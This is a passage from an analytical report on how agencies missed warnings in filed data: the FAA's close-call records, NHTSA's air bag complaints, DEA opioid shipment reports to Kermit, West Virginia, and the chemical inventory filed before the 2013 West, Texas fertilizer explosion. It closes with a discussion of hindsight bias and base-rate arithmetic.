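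Reviewing incidents one at a time made the pattern harder to see. Between June 2022 and May 2025, FAA software flagged 874 encounters around the airport as potentially risky, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. If a helicopter pilot had permission to use visual separation, a close pass might break no rule, and the reviewer could close the case.

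NHTSA's screeners also found it hard to identify a trend from single complaints. In roughly the year before the GM recall, they received 926 complaints about the affected cars and sent 27 for closer review. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front air bags had failed to open. Specialists dismissed all eleven with notes such as "no actionable trend indicated". The nuclear regulator's precursor programme handles this problem better because its analysts assess how close each event came to an accident and compare the results across plants.

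At both agencies, it was also unclear who was responsible for spotting the pattern. When the NHTSA screener assigned to monitor the GM air bags left in 2008, the division chief did not reassign the task. In 2010 two employees read a report on another fatal Cobalt crash. One told the DOT Office of Inspector General that he had not reported his findings because screening was not his job. The other did not remember the report, but would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control.

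Around Washington, several organizations each held part of the evidence. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had its pilots' reports but not the FAA's radar data. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Analysts found that 49 percent of helicopter flights had exceeded the altitude limit at some point on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm. One changed its procedures once it found out, which suggests that passing on the information could have reduced the risk.

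### The agencies' defence and the changes since

In its reply to the DOT Office of Inspector General, NHTSA said that eight screeners, four data analysts and 16 investigators had handled 1.6 million records over a decade, and that their work had led to 1,889 recalls. The Army told investigators that Defense Department policy required a flight-data programme but that the department had declined to pay for one.

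Both agencies were short of resources, but NHTSA also set a high threshold for opening investigations. About 70 percent of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall. One of its division chiefs feared that the office would lose credibility with carmakers if it opened too many investigations that did not lead to recalls. Catching rare defects early requires accepting a higher share of false alarms.

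NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. By June 2015 its crash investigators were attending meetings of the panel that chose cases, and staff had begun looking for faults in one system that could disable another. In December 2015 Congress tripled the maximum penalty for a related series of violations, from $35 million to $105 million. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes of automated cars individually.

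In March 2025 the FAA permanently closed the section of Route 4 beside the airport, more than eleven years after a near miss led controllers to propose the closure. The NTSB has since asked the agency to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. In 2022 the FAA had introduced its own process for finding patterns across encounters, but it withdrew the process for revision after three months. When the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, the FAA was still testing the revised version in a few areas and had no date for using it nationwide.

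## Opioid shipment reports and the slow response of the Drug Enforcement Administration

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also held years of data on a deadly hazard but seldom analysed them. It licenses the companies, pharmacies and doctors that handle opioid painkillers, and drug companies must report to the agency where they ship these drugs. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), between 2006 and 2012 distributors sent more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, two common opioids, to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people.

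Lead time is harder to define here than for a plane crash, because the opioid epidemic had no single date. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) reports that fatal opioid overdoses rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl caused much of the later increase, but many users had started on prescription pills, so a shipment report that the DEA read a year late could still have prevented deaths.

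### Two duties to report

Manufacturers and distributors report each shipment of the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS (the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). Each report lists the drug, the quantity, the seller and the buyer. Companies file at least quarterly, and the filing doesn't require them to judge whether a sale looks suspicious.

The second duty does require judgement. Companies must watch for suspicious orders, which federal rules define as orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A company that finds one must tell the DEA and must not ship the drugs.

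Suppose a pharmacy buys 20,000 pills a month from each of five distributors. Each distributor sees only a fairly large customer, while ARCOS shows the total of 100,000 pills, but only after the pharmacy has received them. A distributor can file a suspicious-order report before delivery, and the report can include facts that no sales record contains, such as a car park full of cars with out-of-state number plates.

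### Pills per resident in Kermit

McKesson is one of three companies that control about 85 percent of American drug distribution. In 2006 and 2007 it supplied the Kermit pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1. The committee gives McKesson's two-year total as more than 5.66 million doses in one passage and nearly five million in another. The larger figure works out as follows:

5,660,000 doses ÷ 2 years ÷ 406 residents ≈ 6,970 per resident per year, or about 19 a day

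The smaller figure gives about 17 a day, and neither includes what other distributors sent.

A high number of doses per resident proves little by itself, because a pharmacy may serve a whole county, and a town with a large hospital or a mail-order pharmacy would have a similarly high number. Comparing similar pharmacies is a better test. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area each received between 1.48 and 2.66 million doses from 2006 through 2016. Sav-Rite's yearly average was roughly 8 to 14 times theirs.

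DEA officials told the committee that before 2010 ARCOS needed too much manual work and contained too many errors for staff to search it for suspects. Staff mostly used it to strengthen cases against people they already suspected. Yet in November 2005 the DEA used ARCOS reports from October to question McKesson about its sales to six internet pharmacies in the Miami area. The errors evidently didn't stop the agency from finding large buyers when it looked. At a hearing in 2018, Robert Patterson, the DEA's acting head, agreed that the raw data would have been enough to reveal the shipments to Kermit.

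### What happened to the reports

ARCOS was slow partly because some companies filed monthly and others quarterly. Staff often waited a year for complete figures, so they could not identify a problem that emerged in 2018 until 2019.

The ARCOS database also left out drugs that the law placed in less restrictive categories, including as many as nine opioid compounds. One was tramadol, which medical examiners in Florida had detected in 949 fatal overdoses. The database also omitted benzodiazepines, sedatives that feature in more than 30 percent of opioid overdoses. An official told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the DEA was "missing the cocktails". These gaps do not explain what happened in Kermit, because ARCOS covered both hydrocodone and oxycodone.

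The DEA did an even worse job of handling suspicious-order reports. It built a central database for them in 2008, but federal rules required companies to notify their local field office, and the DEA created no way to transfer those reports to the database. The inspector general's staff found that the database contained reports from only 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had previously broken the rules and had signed agreements to report to headquarters. When the reviewers asked field offices for the other companies' reports, staff at several sites could not find them. One manager called the database a "joke" and said field staff had no access to it until 2017.

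GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Usefulness of Data on Suspicious Opioid Orders* (2020) adds that some field offices kept the reports on paper in accordion folders. The electronic systems alone had collected at least 1.5 million reports since 2014, but DEA officials rarely used the reports to find new suspects. Many recorded only that an order had exceeded a fixed limit and gave no reason for suspicion. Of five field offices that rated the reports, one called them very useful, three moderately or somewhat useful, and one not useful at all. One office described one company's reports as "spot on" because the company investigated its customers on site and sent the evidence.

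Companies also had reason to go from reporting nothing to reporting too much. McKesson filed no suspicious-order reports about West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, the year the DEA served it with a warrant and a subpoena over its Colorado warehouse. It then filed more than 10,000 in under four and a half years. A company under investigation for reporting too little takes less risk if it reports almost everything, but the DEA then has to find the serious cases itself.

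Distributors couldn't see what a pharmacy bought from their competitors. In 2018 the DEA gave them a search tool that covered a customer's other suppliers, and it added more detail in 2019. But a distributor with thousands of customers could look up only one at a time, and only one employee could log in. The DEA was reluctant to provide finer detail because distributors might use it to study their rivals' business.

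### Quotas, suspension orders and the 2016 law

The DEA itself had approved the growth in supply. Each year it sets the maximum amount of each opioid that manufacturers may produce, after receiving the Food and Drug Administration's estimate of medical need. It raised the limit for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and made no large cut until 2017. The higher national quota may have made rising shipments look like ordinary medical demand, though it couldn't justify 19 pills a day per resident in one town. The DEA also had to avoid leaving patients without pain relief, and by 2003 it had told Congress's auditors that the right level was hard to find.

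The agency did act against pill mills, clinics that hand out large amounts of drugs without a legitimate medical purpose. Two operations in Florida in 2011 and 2012 led to 118 arrests and closed at least 40 pain clinics. The DEA's strongest tool was the immediate suspension order, which stops a doctor, pharmacy or distributor from handling controlled drugs at once. An order to show cause is slower, because its target can usually keep working until the case ends. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted both:

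| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The end of the Florida operations explains part of the fall in suspensions. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspension orders from 2010 to 2012, and for only one in the next five years. But suspensions in the rest of the country also fell, from an average of about 26 a year to about 8.

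A court case probably contributed to the DEA's slow response. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked a suspension order against Cardinal Health, another of the three big distributors, because the DEA had not shown him enough evidence. The DEA presented more and won, but the judge criticized how it prepared cases. The agency's lawyers became more cautious and often wanted a medical expert's testimony before approving an order. Patterson described their relations with investigators as "toxic", and investigators grew reluctant to bring them cases.

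Prosecutors also asked the DEA to postpone suspensions while they built criminal cases. Sav-Rite No. 1 kept its licence for more than two years after a 2009 raid closed its owner's other pharmacy. It received another one to two million doses in that time, and its owner eventually went to prison.

In April 2016 Congress made immediate suspensions harder by requiring the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. The Washington Post and the television programme *60 Minutes* reported in October 2017 that drug distributors had lobbied for the law and that it had crippled enforcement. Two days later, the law's sponsor, Representative Tom Marino, withdrew as the nominee to run the White House drug policy office.

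Suspension orders fell by nearly 70 percent in fiscal 2013, before Marino introduced the first version of the bill, so the law cannot have caused the initial drop. In fiscal 2018, under the law's stricter standard, the DEA issued as many orders as in the previous three years combined. Industry pressure may have made officials cautious before the law passed, but the Cardinal case and the internal quarrels fit the timing of the drop better.

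The DEA also had few people to follow up on the data. In 2006 it had two investigators in West Virginia for diversion, the leakage of legal drugs into illegal use, when the state was tied with New Mexico for the country's highest overdose death rate. Headquarters judged field offices by whether they completed a fixed plan of inspections. One office ran its own campaign against pharmacies that dispensed large amounts, and 134 licence holders gave up their registrations, but the office's manager felt that her superiors just wanted the inspection plan completed.

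### The distributors' defence

The distributors argued that they did not create demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies for drugs that licensed doctors had prescribed. McKesson's chief executive, John Hammergren, told Congress in 2018 that only the DEA could see the whole market. The DEA's practice, for reasons of due process, was also not to tell distributors which customers it suspected. This lack of information is a good defence where a pharmacy spread its orders among many suppliers.

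The distributors' defence is weak in the case of Kermit. *Combating the Opioid Epidemic* (2018), a hearing record published by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, counters that the law required distributors to know their customers. McKesson could have seen the problem in its own sales figures. In 2007 it shipped Sav-Rite, a pharmacy in Kermit, an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, 36 times the limit in its own monitoring programme. Its file on the pharmacy contained one document, the owner's declaration that the pharmacy sold only on legitimate prescriptions.

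Distributors could also ask a pharmacy for its dispensing records, which show the total volume of controlled drugs, the prescribing doctors and how customers paid. A distributor could use these records to get some idea of what the pharmacy bought from other suppliers.

Cardinal had lapses too. In June 2008 it raised the monthly hydrocodone limit for a pharmacy in Williamson, West Virginia, five times in two weeks, from about 10,000 doses to 155,000. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found no explanation in Cardinal's files. The DEA and the companies could each assume that the other was watching, but the DEA's failure to use its data doesn't excuse the companies, which had a separate duty to stop such orders.

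### The public release of the data

Journalists got results from a small part of the data before the rest became public. In December 2016 the Charleston Gazette-Mail reported that distributors had sent West Virginia 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills over six years, while 1,728 residents fatally overdosed on those two drugs. In *Combating the Opioid Epidemic*, DeGette (2018) recalls that the House committee cited these figures in its first letters to distributors in May 2017.

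The Gazette-Mail's owner and The Washington Post then went to court for the national records. The DEA and the drug companies objected, but the newspapers won on appeal, and a federal judge in Ohio released the data in July 2019. The Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012 and let readers look up their own county.

Local governments suing the industry had received the data in confidence a year earlier and used it to identify the companies that had supplied their areas. In 2022 the three big distributors completed a settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the formula for dividing the money took account of where the pills had gone.

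The shipment figures did not establish who was to blame. In 2022, a federal judge rejected a claim by the West Virginia city of Huntington and its county, reasoning that doctors' prescriptions had driven the volume. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2025 and sent the case back. Shipments of these pills had peaked years before the public could read the national data, so the data served mainly as evidence about the past.

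### Reforms since 2018

In October 2018 Congress ordered the DEA to collect all suspicious-order reports in one database, share ARCOS data with distributors every quarter, and send analyses every six months to the states with the worst opioid abuse. Distributors that ignore the data can face penalties. The database opened a year later, and companies that use it must give a reason for their suspicion. But GAO reported in January 2020 that companies could still notify the DEA by other means, including on paper.

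The DEA told GAO about one automated test it ran on the ARCOS data each quarter. The test compared large purchases in an area with the area's population, which is essentially the calculation for Kermit. GAO recommended more automated tests, such as one for unusual numbers of deleted transactions, and the DEA agreed to develop them.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) examines what doctors and other practitioners disclose to the DEA about themselves. It doesn't show whether the agency now uses shipment data well, but it shows a similar weakness in checking. Between fiscal 2022 and 2024, software approved about 1.5 million licence renewals without further review by staff. Auditors checked 300 practitioners and found eight with arrests and periods of professional probation on their state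 records. The rules required DEA staff to refer all eight to an investigator, but they referred only two.

The DEA had 511 diversion investigators in 2017 and planned to have about 1,100 within a decade. By April 2025 it had fewer than 700 to oversee more than 1.9 million practitioners. It does not schedule routine inspections of these practitioners and generally investigates them after a complaint or tip.

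## Ammonium nitrate filings before the West, Texas explosion

On April 17, 2013, fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, ammonium nitrate in the warehouse exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had reported the chemical's name and quantity on a single form. The officials responsible for West needed to read only that form, whereas the DEA had to look for warnings among millions of shipment records.

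### What the form contained

The form was a Tier II inventory, the yearly chemical list that the 1986 right-to-know law requires. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the company sent the form to the Texas Department of State Health Services, the McLennan County emergency planning committee and the town's volunteer fire department.

Information about how a chemical behaves in a fire belongs in the manufacturer's safety data sheet, and a company does not have to include it on the form. The law lets a company send the three recipients a list of its chemicals instead of the sheets. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted in its preliminary findings that West Fertilizer had not sent the sheet for ammonium nitrate.

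Without the sheet, a firefighter could easily misjudge the chemical. Ammonium nitrate does not burn by itself, but it makes other materials burn more fiercely. It can also detonate if a fire heats it in a confined space, especially if it contains a contaminant such as fuel oil.

The sheets would have been only of limited help. Both of West's suppliers warned that ammonium nitrate could explode if confined. One advised firefighters to withdraw from a "massive" fire if they could not fight it with unmanned hoses, but did not define "massive". The other told them to flood the fire with water and did not mention keeping a distance. After the explosion, the second supplier changed its advice to say that if flames have engulfed the building, firefighters should let it burn and evacuate everyone within at least half a mile.

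### How much ammonium nitrate, and how much warning

Published figures for the ammonium nitrate at West range from 30 to 270 tons because they measure different things:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 270 tons | The amount on the company's Tier II form |
| 100 tons | A railcar that workers had not yet unloaded |
| 40 to 60 tons | The stock in the warehouse on the day |
| About 30 tons | The part that detonated, by the board's estimate |

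Federal investigators of firefighter deaths put the amount that detonated at 40 to 60 tons, the whole stock in the warehouse. The form also listed anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertilizer. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* gives the reported amount as 110,000 pounds, though the tanks held about 34,000 pounds on the day of the fire. The larger figures are more useful for planning, because firefighters cannot know in advance how full a warehouse will be.

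The company had reported its ammonia every year from 2000, but it included ammonium nitrate only in its 2012 report. According to most accounts, it filed this report in 2012. FireRescue1, summarizing a Reuters investigation, dates the company's notice to the county committee to February 2012, 14 months before the explosion. If "2012" means the year the report covered, it was due on March 1, 2013, 47 days before the explosion. Either way, there was enough time to warn a small fire department to stay away from a burning warehouse.

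### Gaps between the rules

The right-to-know law exempts fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to "the ultimate customer". West Fertilizer sold mainly to local farmers, but it blended ingredients into fertilizer, and the EPA does not apply the exemption to such ingredients. The agency had explained this to an industry group's lawyer in 2010 but had published little general guidance. The county committee treated both of the company's chemicals as exempt, and said the state had agreed. The county's emergency plan therefore did not mention the plant.

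This was a clear mistake for ammonia, which the law classes as an extremely hazardous substance. The retailer exemption does not remove the duty to plan for such substances. Ammonium nitrate is not in that class, so although the company had to report it, the committee would have had no legal duty to plan for it even if it had read the law correctly.

The EPA also runs the Risk Management Program, which requires plants to analyse and prepare for possible accidents. It applies only to listed chemicals, which do not include ammonium nitrate. In the early 1990s the agency considered adding substances that can react violently, but decided it had no adequate way to estimate their effects on neighbours. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board identified 167 earlier accidents with such chemicals and asked both the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to cover them. Neither had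 done so by 2013. West Fertilizer was in the program because of its ammonia, so it analysed the danger of an ammonia leak but not the danger from the warehouse next to the tanks.

OSHA's main rule on dangerous chemical processes also left out ammonium nitrate and exempted retailers. An older OSHA rule did cover storage of the chemical, but it allowed wooden bins and required sprinklers only above 2,500 tons. OSHA had last inspected the West site in 1985. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) reported that OSHA lacked the information it needed to target ammonium nitrate sites for inspection. Texas had that information for West on the Tier II form.

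The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a separate reporting system to protect chemicals from theft and sabotage, but West Fertilizer did not file with it. The board concluded that the company should have, because its stock was up to 60 times the 2,000-pound threshold. DHS officials were less certain, because the threshold counts only material in transportable containers and they told GAO that they did not know how the company had stored its ammonium nitrate. Looking for fire hazards was not a security inspector's job, though an inspector might have noticed them.

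GAO also compared three lists of Texas sites with ammonium nitrate: the Tier II data, the DHS filings and a state fertilizer register. Only 17 of the 189 sites listed appeared on all three, so an official with one list would have missed many sites. The number of companies that broke the law can't be inferred from the mismatch, because different reporting rules account for some of it.

### What the recipients did with it

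The county committee's rules called for four meetings a year. *TX Firefighters Focused Concern On Toxic Gases*, a news report from May 2013, found that the committee had not held a full meeting since 2011. Frank Patterson, the county's emergency operations coordinator, had not read the company's report. Many volunteer fire departments have very little money and depend on such committees to tell them about chemical dangers.

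The fire department had its own copy of the filing, and some of its members knew that the warehouse contained ammonium nitrate but did not expect it to explode. The department had drilled for an ammonia leak but not for an ammonium nitrate fire. Texas required no training for volunteer firefighters, and only two of the volunteers who died had taken even the introductory course on hazardous materials. That course might not have helped much, because the state's 349-page training manual on the subject did not cover fertilizer explosions.

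During the fire, the crew therefore concentrated on keeping the ammonia tanks from rupturing. Firehouse's *State* (2014) reports that firefighter Cody Dragoo, who died in the explosion, told a colleague that the ammonium nitrate "could never get hot enough for it to go off". According to the Associated Press' *Texas agency*, Brian Renegar, a volunteer firefighter who had once worked at the plant, drove to the scene and warned the chief that it was going to blow. Renegar's warning did not get the crew out, so one more line on a form might not have done so either without training.

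The report thus failed on the fourth and fifth of the six questions, whether a recipient understood it and whether the recipient could and would act on it. The firefighters lacked expertise, the committee was barely functioning, and the law did not require anyone to write a plan in response to an ammonium nitrate report. The fire department could have asked to inspect the site, and the company would have had to let it in. But the department could not have ordered sprinklers or concrete bins, because neither Texas nor McLennan County had a fire code.

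The company's insurers had money at stake but did no better. One had dropped West Fertilizer a few years earlier for failing to fix safety problems, though its surveys had not covered the hazards of ammonium nitrate. The next insurer seems never to have inspected the plant, and insured it for $1 million. The explosion caused about $230 million in insured losses.

### Whether planning would have prevented the disaster

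Better use of the form would probably not have prevented the fire. In January 2016 the possible causes still included faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart and arson. That May, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced its finding that somebody had set the fire deliberately. Preventing the explosion would have required changes to the building, which had wooden bins, a store of combustible seed and no sprinklers. The board thinks sprinklers could have put out the fire before the ammonium nitrate detonated. Inspectors alerted by the form might have persuaded the owner to install them, but nobody could have required it.

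Planning could more easily have saved lives. In 2009 a welder accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate at a plant in Bryan, about 100 miles from West. Firefighters there knew what the chemical could do, so they let the building burn, and the authorities evacuated more than 80,000 people. The city and its neighbours wrote a report on what they had learned, but the board found no sign that it had reached West's fire department.

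In May 2014 a similar warehouse burned in Athens, Texas, with about 70 tons of ammonium nitrate on site. The fire chief had studied the West explosion and visited the warehouse several times. He had made the owner keep a diesel tractor outside to reduce the risk of contamination. During the fire, he pulled his crew back, the police evacuated the area, and nobody was hurt.

At both of those fires, crews who understood the hazard retreated, and the same right-to-know law applied. Neither fire caused an explosion, so they do not prove how many people a retreat would have saved at West. The 12 responders who died there would have had the most to gain from retreating. Evacuating the neighbours in 20 minutes would have been harder, since they included the residents of a 145-bed nursing home about 500 feet away. Two of the three members of the public who died were fatally injured in an apartment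 complex even closer to the explosion.

### Changes since 2013

Federal agencies now share more of their data and have combined more than 300,000 facility records in an EPA database. In 2018, OSHA began targeted inspections of fertilizer sites in seven states, including Texas. Congress let the legal authority for the DHS security filings lapse in July 2023.

The main gaps in the accident-prevention rules remain. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the EPA add ammonium nitrate to its list of covered chemicals, but the board has no enforcement powers (Texas Tribune, 2016). The EPA issued guidance on safe storage but left its list unchanged when it revised the program in 2017. OSHA tried to narrow its exemption for retailers in 2015, but a judge's decision spared sellers of ammonium nitrate from tougher scrutiny, the Center for Public Integrity reports. By August 2025, OSHA had not decided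 whether to add the chemical to its own list and was reviewing its plans to align them with the Trump administration's deregulatory priorities.

The EPA has meanwhile changed its rules for the roughly 12,000 plants in its program several times. Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, compares the process to ping-pong because the Obama administration strengthened the rules, the first Trump administration weakened them in 2019, and the Biden administration strengthened them again in 2024.

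In February 2026 the EPA proposed another reversal in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Mills and Brogdon (2026), in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, list requirements that plants would no longer have to meet, including some outside audits, analyses of safer technology and sharing of information with the public. Emerson, Rice and colleagues (2026) report that the EPA considers some of the 2024 requirements duplicates of OSHA's. Under either version, the program would cover a plant like West Fertilizer because of its ammonia, but not a store that holds only ammonium nitrate.

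Public access to Tier II reports is also uneven, although the law entitles people to request them from state and local bodies. Missouri and Tennessee told GAO they would answer only written requests about specific sites. GAO could not make such requests because it was trying to find out which sites existed. Pennsylvania refused to give PublicSource its records of ammonia and ammonium nitrate stocks, citing public safety. The concern is serious, because a terrorist used ammonium nitrate to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

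Secrecy also keeps the information from people with a strong reason to use it. The Associated Press obtained records from 28 states and found schools, hospitals and nursing homes within the possible blast zones of more than 120 storage sites, PBS reports. In West, the intermediate school was 552 feet from the plant. Two months before the explosion, the principal saw a fire at the plant and called 911, and the school evacuated its pupils for half an hour. The company had not told the school it would be burning pallets and brush. The school district then asked for notice of future burns. The school was empty on the evening of April 17, when the explosion damaged the building beyond repair.

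## Hindsight, base rates and claims that a filing foretold a crisis

The Texas lists that GAO compared included 189 sites with ammonium nitrate, so someone reading only the forms would have had little reason to single out the one in West before it exploded. The entry on the company's chemical inventory looked like an obvious warning only afterwards. Most of the cases so far have the same weakness as evidence, because they start from a disaster and work backwards to the documents. Someone who reads a file this way knows what to look for and seldom learns how many harmless companies filed something similar.

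### How an outcome changes what people see

The standard experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), a reprint of the original paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes giving Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account had four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing the result. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence that presented a different ending to each group as true, so three of the four received a false ending.

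In one version of the test, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Students led to believe, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among those who read no ending. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

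The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account said that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students rated the relevance of this detail at about 4.3 out of 7 if they had read no ending and 5.8 if they had read that the British won. A sentence in an old filing can likewise seem more important once readers know that a crisis followed.

A British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than they looked, so it's reasonable to learn something from the result. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to guess what people who knew no ending had answered. The result of the war is not evidence of what those people answered, yet the students' guesses for the reported ending were still 8.7 points too high. Students who tried to answer as if they had never read the ending did no better, rating it 9.2 points too high.

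Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision much closer to a regulator's. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent.

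In one group, 25 students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, and 6 chose to hire an operator. A second group of 26 heard the same testimony at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only what the city could have known, but 15 held the city liable. In a third group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes, but this made no difference, and 14 of 25 held the city liable.

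Part of the gap may exist because a trial is more about blame than a planning hearing is. Professional training does not seem to remove hindsight bias, though. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 study that found the same bias in judges.

### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is real on average but smaller than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0 to 27 percent of people, depending on the task. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, close to the earlier result when converted to the same scale. The bias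 was just as large in studies that tried to reduce it.

Direct replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of 0.12. The results of the two failures are described in almost the same words, so they may share a sample.

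Hindsight also has a limited effect on memory. *Hindsight bias redefined* (Fessel, Epstude and Roese, 2009) found that participants who knew the outcome were still well aware that their earlier judgements had been uncertain. On this evidence, an investigator who calls a report alarming is probably exaggerating somewhat but could still be right.

### Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that his experiments owed a good deal to *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter 1962), a book about military intelligence and the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. Afterwards, many people concluded that commanders had been negligent, or that President Roosevelt had let the attack happen.

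Wohlstetter reconstructed the information officials had before the attack on Pearl Harbor and concluded, in a line Fischhoff quotes, that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear." Before the attack, the relevant signals were scattered among several agencies. Ordinary bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. Many other signals pointed to a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia.

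The political scientist Erik Dahl disputes that the necessary signals were there. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared intelligence failures with successes and found that success depended on precise tactical intelligence and on commanders willing to act on it. His main contrast with Pearl Harbor is the Battle of Midway six months later. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, navy codebreakers had by then learned to read part of a key Japanese naval code and worked out that Midway was the target. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers there.

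If Wohlstetter is right, the navy might have done better by sorting its existing reports more effectively, whereas Dahl's explanation implies that it needed a report it did not have. The pilots' complaints about the 737 MAX fit Dahl's explanation, because they did not mention that MCAS relied on a single sensor, and better sorting could not have revealed it. The reports of close calls over the Potomac fit Wohlstetter's, because some of them described the hazard exactly but were among thousands of others.

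### The chance of disaster after an alarming report

How worried a recipient should be depends on how common disasters are, as well as on how alarming the report looks. Let D stand for a disaster within the year and R for an alarming report. The probability of a disaster given such a report is

P(D | R) = P(D and R) ÷ P(R)

Alarming reports come from two kinds of filer. Some are heading for disaster, and their share of all filers is P(R | D) × P(D). The others are not, and their share is P(R | no D) × P(no D). Putting these into the first formula gives Bayes' rule:

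P(D | R) = P(R | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(R | D) × P(D) + P(R | no D) × P(no D)]

Suppose 10,000 companies file reports and 10 of them meet with disaster each year, a base rate of 0.1 percent. A warning sign appears in the reports of 80 percent of the companies heading for disaster and 5 percent of the rest, or 8 companies in the first group and about 500 in the second. A company whose report contains the sign therefore has about a 1.6 percent chance of disaster (8 in about 508).

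The sign is quite a good predictor, since disaster is nearly 16 times as likely when it appears as it is overall. Yet an official who dismissed every alarm would still be right more than 98 percent of the time, and would grow confident in doing so before the first disaster. Real predictors also raise many false alarms. The bankruptcy model that used the text of annual reports flagged about 765 filings to catch 22 failures.

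More information can change the answer a great deal:

| What the recipient does | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one report per company | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Waits for a second, independent alarm | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Waits for a second alarm that mostly repeats the first | 7.2 | 300 | 2.3% |
| Looks only at 500 riskier companies | 4 | 25 | 14% |
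| Follows up each first alarm with a brief inspection | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |

In the second row, each report shows the sign for 80 percent of companies heading for disaster and 5 percent of the others, whatever the earlier report contained. The odds of disaster start at 1 to 999, and each report with the sign multiplies them by 16 (80 divided by 5). Two such reports raise the odds to 256 to 999, a probability of about 20 percent. A third would raise the probability to 80 percent, but about half the companies heading for disaster would not show the sign in all three reports.

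Repeated reports are seldom that independent. If a healthy company has an odd accounting policy, it will probably look odd again next year. The third row assumes that a second alarm follows the first at 60 percent of healthy companies and 90 percent of those in real danger, so the second report adds very little. McKesson's 10,000 suspicious-order reports therefore don't justify 10,000 times as much suspicion as one report. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, describes a similar problem for intelligence analysts, who have to judge whether signals are independent or correlated and whether to alert a superior now or wait for more of them.

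The fourth row assumes that five of the year's ten disasters occur among 500 companies that share a known weakness, such as old equipment or lenders likely to withdraw, so the base rate in this group is 1 percent. Looking only at this group misses the other five disasters, and the benefit shrinks if the weakness itself causes false alarms. If 20 percent of the group's healthy companies showed the sign, the chance that a company showing it would have a disaster would fall from 14 percent to about 4 percent.

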